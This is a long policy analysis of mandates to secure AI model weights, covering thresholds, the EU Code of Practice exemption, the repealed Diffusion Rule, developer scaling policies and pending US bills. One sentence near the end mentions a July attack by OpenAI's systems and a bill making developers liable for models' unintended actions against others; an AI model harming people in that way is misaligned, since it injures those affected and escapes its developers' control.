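Privacy law provides some evidence that compliance costs can help large companies. The EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018, which made processing personal data more expensive and legally riskier. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. Within a week of the start of enforcement, the websites had cut their use of suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%.

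The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018. It lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. Johnson and colleagues found that Google and Facebook had gained share. A rule can therefore favour large companies for a long time when regulators enforce it seriously.

Johnson and colleagues suggest two reasons why the GDPR might have this effect. Larger suppliers have more resources for compliance, and websites may prefer them because their products are better. The first reason also applies to AI developers, but the second is less relevant to weight security. The GDPR made websites reconsider which suppliers they trusted with visitors' data, whereas an AI company's customers lose nothing directly if someone steals the weights. A website can also drop an advertising service far more easily than a company can replace the model behind its software. The 17% figure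 is therefore a poor forecast for AI, although the study is good evidence that concentration can rise quickly after a rule takes effect.

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made listed companies assess their internal financial controls and have an auditor check the assessment. Small companies complained about the cost for years, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest from the auditor's check. The exemption made sense because a small company's false accounts mostly hurt its own investors. It is a weaker precedent for weight security because the harm from a stolen model depends on what the model can do, not on the size of the company that lost it.

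### The open letter of July 2026

In July 2026 a public argument broke out over whether AI rules protect the largest developers. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, and the Trump administration was considering measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. The letter urged Washington not to restrict open models.

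The signatories argued that open models increase competition, lower prices and let customers avoid depending on one supplier. They wrote that relying on a few closed models "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers" and creates single points of failure. They conceded that open weights carry real risks, but said defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They also warned that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas.

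Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is a later copy with far more signatures, and it also lists Amazon but not Anthropic. Critics, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business.

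Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models. He wrote that barring American businesses from using them would not stop criminals or foreign armies, and that although it would shield American AI companies from competition, "that has never been my goal". He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He proposed tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt from the tests. He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control but doubted that open models necessarily help defenders more than attackers.

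Sacks's charge is hard to prove or disprove, because Anthropic would benefit commercially from some of the measures it recommends on safety grounds. Chip controls and action against distillation would weaken its Chinese competitors. But the signatories had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that build on them. OpenAI and Google signed as well, but this is weak evidence that closed developers don't want protection, since they gave up very little by signing.

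The dispute was about limits on open models, and neither side argued for or against a duty to guard closed ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open models would favour closed developers, and that a few dominant companies might capture their regulators. A weight-security mandate would do nearly the opposite, because closed developers would bear its costs. It could still help Anthropic and OpenAI against smaller closed companies, but they would have little reason to seek it as protection from open models such as Kimi.

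### Thresholds

Legislators have tried to spare small companies by setting minimum sizes. New York's law, the Illinois bill and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in Congress, share California's threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The congressional draft also exempts developers with annual revenue of $50 million or less, whereas the state measures use revenue only to decide which developers have heavier duties.

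The computing threshold already excludes most start-ups. An Nvidia H200 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a developer achieves 40% of that rate, 10^26 operations take 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $180 million at the rental price of $2.60 an hour. The Pentagon's three-year cost figure for a small company is about 2% of that amount, and its figure for a larger company is about 18%.

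But efficient models can fall below the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter the model uses to process that token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Developers have usually reported training on a few tens of trillions. Unless later stages of training add a great deal of computation, an American company could build a closed model like K3 without coming under the law.

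Revenue is a worse test because a start-up can raise billions from investors and train an excellent model before it sells anything. If the law exempts such a company, thieves will target it instead of Anthropic, and under the weakest-link rule much of the benefit of everyone else's security disappears. A sharp revenue threshold also penalises growth. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a developer whose revenue rises from $49 million to $51 million ends up with $8 million less to spend.

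### Tiered duties

A better approach is to base the duties on a model's abilities. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes three tiers. Low-risk models would remain almost unregulated, and developers of medium-risk models would have to test them and keep the weights secret. The most dangerous models would require government-audited data centres and security clearances for staff. Arnold would assign models to tiers by abilities such as strategic planning and autonomous decision-making. This fits the earlier formula better than a revenue limit does, because the monthly harm *h* depends on the stolen model's abilities.

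In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) study seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and warn that overly strict rules could create barriers for small firms. They recommend matching requirements to a company's risk and its capacity to comply. These two aims conflict when a small company has a dangerous model. Relaxing the standard in that case would leave the model exposed, so it would be better to keep the standard and help the company meet it.

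Cheaper checks could also help smaller developers, but they may be less reliable. According to the Federal Register, a small contractor that assesses itself at CMMC Level 2 spends about $37,000 over three years, roughly a third of the cost of outside certification. The Pentagon introduced outside checks partly because its inspector general had found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently apply the security measures they had promised.

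Friedman (2025) reports in *DOD considers costs for small businesses to comply with CMMC AQ requirements* that the Pentagon is also phasing in its rule over three years, partly to limit the cost to small firms. An AI developer given that long to comply could train several generations of models and have them stolen before the deadline. But some delay is unavoidable at the higher security levels because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, securing facilities and hardware supply chains will likely take years.

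### Shared sites and public money

Small developers could also share the cost of security by renting computing from cloud companies. Many already use these companies' data centres, which RAND says automatically give customers a range of protections. Cloud companies would recover the fixed cost of extra security through the hourly price of a chip. If that security cost $500 million a year at one site and customers paid in proportion to their use, a developer that used 2% of the site would pay $10 million a year.

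Nevo proposes that the US government start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them from scratch. In an emergency, these sites could also hold a model that proved after training to be too dangerous to keep elsewhere. Larger sites would follow, owned by the government and run with private partners, much like the national laboratories. One risk is that a spy who got into a shared site could steal several companies' models. Developers might also hesitate to keep their weights on a government site, especially if they had recently quarrelled with the government, as Anthropic had.

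There is a good case for spending public money on model security, because a developer bears only part of the harm when someone steals its model. The Washington think tank IFP (2025) calls the resulting lack of security a market failure and argues that companies that pay for protection against state hackers risk falling behind their rivals. A mandate solves part of this problem without a subsidy by making all domestic rivals pay, but it doesn't apply to rivals abroad.

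The form of the subsidy determines who benefits. Thiergart suggested in her 2025 talk that the government could offer cheaper electricity to developers that reach a given security level. A discount of $10 per megawatt-hour would save about $88 million a year for a developer that uses a gigawatt continuously, and about $440,000 for one that uses five megawatts. Arnold describes government spending on security as a co-investment that would strengthen the leading AI companies financially. This may be good for security, but it would widen the gap between those companies and everyone else. A fixed grant towards each developer's first secure site would help small companies more.

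### Who is left in the middle

After these exemptions, a mandate would put financial pressure on the fairly small group of companies that train models near the frontier, keep them closed and earn far less than the leaders. Companies that publish their weights would have little to guard after release. They include several of the best-known smaller developers, such as Reflection and Poolside in the United States and Mistral in France. The smaller closed developers may matter more than their number suggests, because any new closed competitor to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would first have to be one of them.

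Foreign open models make it harder for the start-up to recover its security costs. Anthropic could recover the illustrative $50 million by adding about one cent to the price of a $15 task, but the start-up, with revenue of $100 million, would have to raise its prices by half even if it lost no customers. Those customers could switch to a Chinese model that anyone can host and whose developer pays nothing to meet American security requirements. The start-up might instead publish its own weights to escape the cost, in which case the mandate would have made another model available to everyone, including potential thieves.

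Slower research threatens the leading developers more than the expense of security does. If strict security slowed the closed developers' research by 10%, they would make 10.8 months of progress in a year instead of 12. Open developers that maintained their pace would cut a four-month lag to 2.8 months. In the earlier example with no lasting harm, the mandate's benefit would fall from $0.9 billion to about $0.5 billion. The loss would be smaller if open developers depend heavily on distillation. Still, a legislator who wants to preserve the lead should worry more about how security rules affect researchers' daily work than about the cost of guards and buildings.

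## Rules that stop applying once an open model is as good

Guarding a model achieves little once anyone can download a better one. In the earlier formula, a mandate's benefit falls to roughly zero when an open model catches up, so a law could reasonably end the duty at that point, as the EU's Code of Practice does. The AI Diffusion Rule, a US export control issued in January 2025, had a similar clause, but the government has since repealed the rule.

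### The exemption in the EU Code

Commitment 6 of the Code requires signatories to protect their most capable models against theft. The final text, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), exempts a model if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that the public can download, so an equally good open model is not enough for an exemption. AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5 at hacking, but that finding alone would not exempt Mythos 5.

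The Code doesn't explain how to compare models that are good at different things. Take three imaginary models with these test scores:

| Model | Hacking | Biology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Open model A | 80 | 30 | 55 |
| Open model B | 50 | 60 | 55 |

If only model A is out and the rule compares average scores, the closed model is exempt, even though a thief would still gain some ability in biology. If the rule requires a single open model to be better on every test, the developer must keep guarding the closed model even after B comes out, because neither A nor B beats it on both tests. Stealing the closed model would be pointless once B is out, since the thief could download A for hacking and B for biology.

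The exemption applies only to Commitment 6, so the developer must still assess the model's risks and report on them to the AI Office. Following the Code also does not prove that a company complies with the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and contains no exemption for those that an open model has overtaken. A company relying on the Code's exemption might still have to explain why it considers little or no protection adequate.

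Read literally, the exemption applies even if the better model became downloadable because a thief posted it online. One company's security failure could then end the duty for rivals with weaker models. This fits the exemption's purpose, because attackers can use a leaked model as easily as one its developer published.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or Diffusion Rule, restricted where companies could send model weights and set security conditions for storing them abroad. A company needed a licence to export a closed model's weights to any country if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. Companies based in the US or 18 partner countries could use an exception if they met certain security requirements. The bureau would normally refuse a licence for most other recipients. The rule also applied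 to weights that foreign developers had trained on chips made with American technology, but it did not restrict customers' remote use of models.

The exemption covered published weights, including those that someone had trained further, as long as the extra training stayed below a limit of at least 2 × 10^25 operations. That limit was generous, and further training can turn a published model into a considerably better one, which its developer could then keep closed. Z.ai, for example, built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2.

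A closed model was also exempt if it was weaker than the best published one. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to divert the weaker model's weights when a better model was available to everyone. The rule expressed this as a rising threshold:

threshold = the larger of 10^26 and *C*

*C* is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open model, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". In January 2025, the bureau knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it set the initial threshold at 10^26.

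This formula doesn't always exempt the weaker model. Suppose an efficient open developer needs only 2.5 × 10^25 operations to build a model that beats a closed one trained with 2 × 10^26. If *C* refers to the open developer's methods, the threshold stays at 10^26 and the closed model still needs a licence. If *C* refers to the closed developer's less efficient methods, the threshold rises above 2 × 10^26 and the closed model is exempt. The second reading fits the bureau's explanation better, but the wording allows both.

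Nobody had to settle the question, because in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A year later GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect and that the announcement counted as a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. The repeal removed the entry for AI model weights from the export-control list, according to Morrison Foerster.

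The US therefore appears to have no general export control on model weights. The Commerce Department can still try to restrict particular models by letter, as it did with Anthropic's in June. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could later use a temporary category on its control list to publish technical thresholds for all developers. The department would then have to decide again how to treat closed models that open ones have overtaken.

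### Foreign availability in export law

Both exemptions resemble an older principle in US export law called foreign availability, which holds that a control no longer serves its purpose if buyers can get comparable goods elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security used this reasoning to set its starting threshold at 10^26 operations, arguing that controls on models below that level would be ineffective because such models were already "available from foreign sources".

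Congress wrote a test into the Export Administration Act of 1979, and Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations set out the procedure. A product meets the test if a source outside the US can supply it to the country in question, at comparable quality and in quantities large enough to make the American control ineffective. Exporters can ask for an assessment, but the secretary of commerce decides. The president can then keep the control for up to 18 months while the government tries to persuade other countries to cut off the supply.

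The Commerce Department applied the test in 2015 to plasma etching machines, which cut circuit patterns into silicon wafers. SEMI, a trade association for chip-equipment makers, had requested the assessment. The department found that a Chinese manufacturer already made comparable machines in sufficient quantity, and the government then dropped its export control on them.

Quantity hardly matters for open models because people can copy them easily, whereas a factory can build only so many etching machines. The test for a model therefore depends on quality, which is much harder to establish for a model than for a machine with published specifications.

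A government doesn't have to lift an export control just because comparable products are available abroad. In 1996 President Clinton ordered that export controls on encryption could continue even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the formal test for foreign availability would not apply. Most of those controls lasted until January 2000.

### Company policies that depend on rivals

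Some developers also make their safety measures depend on other companies, but mostly on how those companies behave rather than how good their models are. The clearest example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still listed by Anthropic as current in December. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

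For models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, but it recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4." It has separately committed to following its industry recommendations, including this one, if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

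Under its old policy, Anthropic had committed to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company now argues that some of its commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because a careful developer that falls behind loses its influence on safety. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, points out that earlier versions already allowed the company to revise its commitments if rivals did not make similar ones.

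Another clause would let companies that accept common rules relax their security against each other. Anthropic writes that participants in an enforced safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". A developer would then set its security to stop the strongest attackers outside the regime. It would still have to trust that members were obeying the rules, including members whose governments have capable spies.

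OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 policies also left room to respond to competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said the company's adoption of its own protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

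These clauses strengthen the case for a mandate on American developers. If Anthropic would accept SL4 provided that OpenAI and Google did too, a federal law could assure it that they would, but could not assure it that competitors in China would.

Anthropic treats open models quite differently than the EU Code does when judging whether a model is dangerous. Its threshold for new biological weapons is whether the model can replace scarce experts, measured against a world with, for example, only the best AI models of 2023, so a better open model doesn't make a closed one seem safer. This avoids the problem Bengio and colleagues describe, in which a series of releases each adds an acceptable amount of risk. But a security duty based on a fixed comparison would continue long after a thief had stopped gaining anything from the weights.

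### When a weaker model is more dangerous

An exemption based on overall ability can end the security duty too early, as in the example with only open model A. An open model can lag much further in one skill than it does overall, as Kimi K3 did on Chrome's V8 flaws. Suppose a company trains a small closed model mainly for hacking, and it scores below Kimi K3 overall but matches the best American models on V8. An exemption based on the general index would let the company stop guarding a model that criminals would very much want to steal.

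When responsible open developers limit a model's hacking ability or filter dangerous biology out of its training data, the model may still do very well on general tests. This makes people more likely to mistake closed models with the dangerous knowledge for obsolete ones.

A better rule would compare models on each danger separately and keep the duty until open models had caught up on all of them. Different open models could count for different dangers, because a thief can download several. In the table's example, the duty would end when model B came out.

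Such a rule must also specify what happens when nobody has a good test, as is the case in biology. If the developer has to show that an open model is at least as dangerous, the duty continues until someone develops a test. If the regulator has to show that the closed model is more dangerous, the duty may never apply. Given the possible scale of a biological attack, it makes more sense to put the burden on the developer, even though some companies would be guarding models that were no longer worth stealing.

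### Training compute as a substitute for ability

The Diffusion Rule used training compute as a rough measure of a model's ability. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that models with the same architecture generally improve with more compute, and it promised to consider better measures as they appeared. But developers keep changing their architectures and training methods. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a developer can match a 10^26-operation model two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. A threshold fixed at 10^26 operations would miss the newer model even though it was just as capable.

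Distillation makes compute an even worse measure, because the student model's total leaves out the operations used to train the teacher model. Compute can also overstate a model's danger, since a company might use 10^26 operations inefficiently and produce a model that isn't worth stealing.

Compute is still a useful measure at the start of training, when there is no finished model to test. Developers set a compute budget in advance, so legislators could use it to decide which models need protection during training. They would then use the tests for each danger to decide when that protection could end. They would have to lower the compute threshold regularly as training became more efficient.

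### Who makes the comparison

Developers have a financial reason to conclude that their models are exempt. The Diffusion Rule allowed exporters to classify their own models, with optional official guidance, or to ask the bureau for a decision. The EU Code has no separate procedure for claiming its exemption, so it appears that developers make the first judgement themselves.

The choice of tests gives a developer a lot of freedom over when to drop its protection. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag was six months shorter on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks than on CAISI's tests, so a closed developer using DeepSeek's benchmarks could have dropped its protection six months too early. A model stolen at that moment would stay ahead of open models for six months. On the earlier illustrative figures, preventing that theft would be worth $1.8 billion.

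The Diffusion Rule relied on widely used benchmarks. Open models tend to do better on public tests than on private ones, so this error would have been more likely even if companies were honest.

Foreign-availability law avoids part of this problem by leaving the decision to the secretary of commerce. The Diffusion Rule moved in the same direction by giving the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) the task of identifying the most powerful open model. A mandate could go further and keep the duty in force until such a body had published its comparison. CAISI and AISI already run suitable tests for hacking. Officials might be slow, or reluctant to announce that a foreign model had overtaken an American one, so the law should also set a deadline for their decision.

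### When one foreign release ends the duty

The exemption in the EU Code has no waiting period. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, any signatory with an inferior closed model could have claimed the exemption that day. A foreign company can therefore decide when a European security duty ends, and its first test results may turn out to be wrong.

A large developer would probably keep most of its security, because its next model needs the same protection. RAND's higher security levels require hardware and buildings that a company can't remove and then restore two months later. The exemption matters more to a small company that isn't preparing another model. The exemption could also be risky if an old and a new model share a network, since an attacker who got in through the old model's weaker defences might reach the new one.

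A waiting period of, say, three months would give independent testers time to check the open model. Suppose one exemption in ten is a mistake, and in those cases the closed model is still two months ahead. If a thief strikes as soon as protection ends, then on the earlier figures the mandate would have been worth 0.15 × $2 billion × 2, or $600 million. With a 10% chance of a mistake, the delay is worth $60 million on average, so it is worthwhile if three more months of security cost less than that.

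A three-month delay would probably justify the cost of SL3. The Pentagon puts the recurring cost of its strictest measures at about $4 million a year for a larger company, or $1 million for three months. An AI developer would probably pay more, but the delay would stop being worthwhile only at 60 times that cost. The comparison is less clear for SL4 and SL5, which have no usable cost estimates.

The delay should be much shorter than the 18 months in foreign-availability law. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by three to eight months. An 18-month delay would therefore keep the duty in force for roughly two years after a typical model's release, when few companies would still be selling it.

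### Escaping the duty by publishing

A developer can also end its duty by publishing the weights itself. Under the EU Code, Commitment 6 applies only until the weights are "publicly available for download or securely deleted". Under the Diffusion Rule, a company that could not get a licence to send its weights to one data centre in Brazil could have published them worldwide without one. The bureau accepted this because it thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time, though it said it would keep watching them.

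The leading closed developers have little reason to use this exit. Publishing would let other companies sell access to the same model, and Anthropic would hardly risk $65 billion in annual revenue to save on security. A developer gains from publishing only if

remaining security costs > profit lost by giving the model away

As open models catch up, a developer gives up less profit by publishing its own model's weights, so it is usually most tempted to publish when doing so would add the least danger. A specialised model can be an exception. For example, a model for designing viruses might have few customers and need expensive protection, even if no open model comes close to it. Its developer could save money by publishing the weights, and the harm could be enormous.

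A law can't usefully require a company to guard weights that everyone already has, but it can require the company to assess the danger before publishing them. Under Commitment 4 of the EU Code, signatories must decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before making it available on the market. A developer that follows the Code therefore can't publish a dangerous model just to avoid paying for security, though it can delete the weights. California's SB 53 is a disclosure law, so it does much less to stop developers from publishing for this reason.

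## Which policy instrument suits a narrow gap and which a wide one

Besides mandating security, a government worried about stolen weights and dangerous open releases could buy only from secure developers, make companies pay for the harm that follows a theft, subsidise security, test models before release or negotiate with Beijing. The narrower the capability gap between open and closed models, the more a government gains from measures that also deal with models anyone can download. Guarding closed weights becomes more valuable as the gap widens. Theft by states needs separate treatment because it can do lasting harm whatever the size of the gap.

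### RAND's four approaches

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways the United States could improve AI developers' security. The strictest is an enforced standard. Congress would create a new institute in the Commerce Department, and developers of high-risk models would have to register them and submit security plans. Officials would inspect developers' sites and try to break into their systems. Penalties could go as far as suspending a company's operations.

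Conditions on federal purchasing would bind only companies that want government business. They would extend FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal use, and require an outside assessor to check each developer. Under industry certification, a consortium would write the standard, require outside audits and publish a list of the companies that passed. Under voluntary collaboration, which has no enforced standard, the government would share intelligence with developers and give them more access to its staff vetting and its penetration testers, who attack systems to find weaknesses.

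| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced standard | High | High | High |
| Conditions on federal purchasing | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are RAND's judgements, drawn from seven American security regimes, expert interviews and earlier research. They don't vary with how far open models lag behind closed ones. A strict standard might deserve its high rating for security and still prevent little crime, if criminals who failed to steal a model could download an equally good one a few weeks later.

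Purchasing conditions also depend on developers wanting to sell to the government and the government wanting to buy. After President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, such conditions would have had little influence on Anthropic, one of the three developers whose weights are most worth stealing.

### Liability, testing and defence

A liability rule could make a developer pay when someone does harm with weights it failed to protect. If courts counted only the extra harm, the developer's liability would automatically increase with the gap. In the earlier example with no lasting harm, a theft one month after release causes $2 billion of extra harm if the lag is two months and $10 billion if it is six.

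But to win damages, victims would have to show that the attacker used the stolen model and couldn't have done the same with an open one. That would be very hard when the gap is narrow. When it is wide, the damages could be far more than a start-up can pay, so liability gives it too little reason to spend on security. And if a foreign state uses a stolen model to spy on people, they will probably never know they have a claim.

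Testing before release can cover both open and closed models, and for an open model it is the last chance to prevent harm at the source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes several tiers of openness, with developers publishing weights only when they have credible evidence that they can sufficiently reduce the risks. It notes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

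At least one leading Chinese developer accepts part of this argument. In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that developers of open models should set more cautious triggers for safety evaluations than closed developers do, because they can't monitor a model or withdraw it after release. Developers would consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it would enable and how well society could cope. The framework is voluntary, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't settle every conflict between openness and safety.

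How well society can cope depends partly on spending on defence, such as fixing software or screening DNA orders. This spending helps against attackers who use open or stolen models, and against those who use no AI. It could also make more open releases acceptable under a framework like Z.ai's.

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a potentially dangerous model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Companies that run critical infrastructure could then test how the model affects their systems. In Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. At that pace, 21 days is long enough for one round of repairs.

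Handing the weights to the NSA creates another copy for thieves to target. If the developer had a 5% chance of having its copy stolen and the NSA had an independent 1% chance, the total risk of theft would be about 6%. Officials could avoid most of the added risk by running their tests on the developer's own servers.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

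The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the clearest rules on weights, at least in its original July text. Large developers would have to publish a framework that includes "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights". This resembles California's law, but the regulator would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would also have to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident even if no one had used them, which would close the gap in the state laws. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

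The regulator would decide how much security this requires and could set the minimum at SL2 or at SL4. A developer counts as large only if it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, so a start-up with an excellent model and no revenue would be exempt. The regulator could raise the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, even as training becomes more efficient.

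Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored the July version and Democrat Lori Trahan cosponsored it. Trahan has since revised the bill without his formal support. Hashim and colleagues describe her version as the least prescriptive of the three proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. Companies would therefore probably keep much of the control over how well they guard their weights.

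The July text could reach foreign open models because its definition of a developer has no nationality limit. It covers any company "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. A Chinese company with American customers would probably qualify, though an efficient model such as Kimi K3 might stay below the threshold. The duty to guard weights applies only to nonpublic weights, but publishing a model's weights could count as a change that requires a new risk assessment.

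The July text is unclear about what happens when an open model is as dangerous as a closed one. Help with a weapon counts towards a model's "catastrophic risk" only if the help is not publicly available. A closed developer could argue that an equally capable open model makes the same help public. But another clause excludes only information that people can find in a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that Congress should not let developers cite each other's models as public sources.

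The regulator would also have trouble acting against an open model after its release. Under the July version, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. The order could stop a planned release if the company obeyed it, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A compulsory licence would at least make the rules public.

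Waiting for approval would also lengthen a developer's internal lead and give thieves more time to steal the model before its release. A licensing law therefore needs a security requirement that begins well before a developer applies for approval.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. A regulator would then know about powerful models that a company never plans to release. The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. This provision seems aimed at incidents such as the July attack by OpenAI's systems, and it is unclear whether it would cover harm a thief deliberately causes with a stolen copy.

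The draft's most unusual power would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. Such a limit could be a good response to dangerous progress, but it would narrow the gap if it applied only to American developers. If they worked at half speed for six months while open developers kept their pace, a four-month lag would shrink to one month. Weight security would matter a great deal during the slowdown, as it would during a complete pause.

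The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reports and penalties in their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Sara Jacobs, 2026), but the announcement does not mention weights. Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three proposals does not mention weight security or foreign open models. The regulators could still require weight security as part of a safety framework. CSIS found that nearly all the state and international frameworks it examined include security measures of this kind.

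Warner's separate bill covers any provider that introduces a dangerous model into American commerce, but a Chinese company is very unlikely to give the NSA its weights. To avoid the minimum fine of $100,000 a day, a provider has to withdraw the model, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. The bill provides for recommendations on developers' own security.

Two narrower bills would support voluntary collaboration. One would let companies share more information about threats such as distillation (Office of Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The other would produce federal guidance on distillation and bring companies together to work on cyber defence (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). If the bills made distillation harder, they would lengthen the lag,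 making weight security more valuable.

### Matching the instrument to the gap

The table below rates how effective each instrument would be against criminals and terrorists relative to its cost. The ratings are rough judgements. A lag of nine to twelve months falls between the last two columns.

| Instrument | Lag under 3 months | Lag of 3 to 9 months | Lag over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced security standard | Fair at SL3, poor above it: a free substitute arrives soon | Good at SL3: the thief's lead lasts for months | Good, with SL4 for the most dangerous models |
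| Conditions on federal purchasing | Fair: little gain, but little burden | Fair: quick to introduce, but developers can decline | Poor alone: one developer outside the scheme is enough for a thief |
| Industry certification | Good: a cheap measure suits a small benefit | Fair: works if all the leading developers join | Poor alone: members may choose lenient rules |
| Voluntary collaboration | Good: cheap, and warnings also help against distillation | Fair: a useful addition to firm rules | Poor alone: security would be uneven |
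| Liability | Poor: victims can't show that the theft mattered | Fair: damages grow with the thief's lead | Fair: a strong incentive for rich companies only |
| Subsidised security | Poor: the money does more good in defence | Fair: pilot sites prepare for a wider gap | Good: small developers can meet a strict standard |
| Defence against misuse | Good: attackers will soon have the ability anyway | Good: defenders have some time to use | Good: open models will catch up eventually |
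| Testing before release | Good if it covers open models, poor if it doesn't | Good: finds dangers in both kinds of model | Good: shows which closed models need the most protection |
| International agreement | Good if it covers open releases, which one country can't control | Good: can add months to the lag | Fair: mainly useful for securing closed models abroad |

An enforced standard can be worth its cost even when the gap is narrow, because SL3 may be fairly cheap. If the three leading American developers each paid what the Pentagon estimates for a large contractor, together they would spend about $33.5 million a year. Suppose the gap is two months, the developers face one theft attempt a year between them, a month after release, and the standard cuts the attempt's chance of success from 20% to 5%. The standard then pays for itself if the stolen model would do at least about $220 million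 more harm a month than an open one.

AI developers will probably have to pay more than that. If they pay ten times as much, a thief would have to do $2.2 billion of extra harm a month to justify the spending at a two-month lag, but only about $450 million at six months and $200 million at twelve. For ordinary hacking, the extra harm is probably small because criminals already have good substitutes. So a strict standard is hard to justify at a narrow gap unless the stolen model has some ability that open models lack.

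The value of testing depends most on which models it covers. When open models are two months behind closed ones, a law that tests only closed models delays the ones criminals are less likely to use. Open developers also cannot recall weights after releasing them, so it would be a mistake to treat open models more leniently just because they are slightly less capable.

The size of the gap matters much less when the thief is a state, because much of the harm continues after the gap closes. The next table covers theft by a leading state, whatever the size of the gap, and shows which American proposals use each instrument. A dash means that the bills and summaries cited above don't mention that instrument.

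| Instrument | Against theft by a leading state | American proposals |
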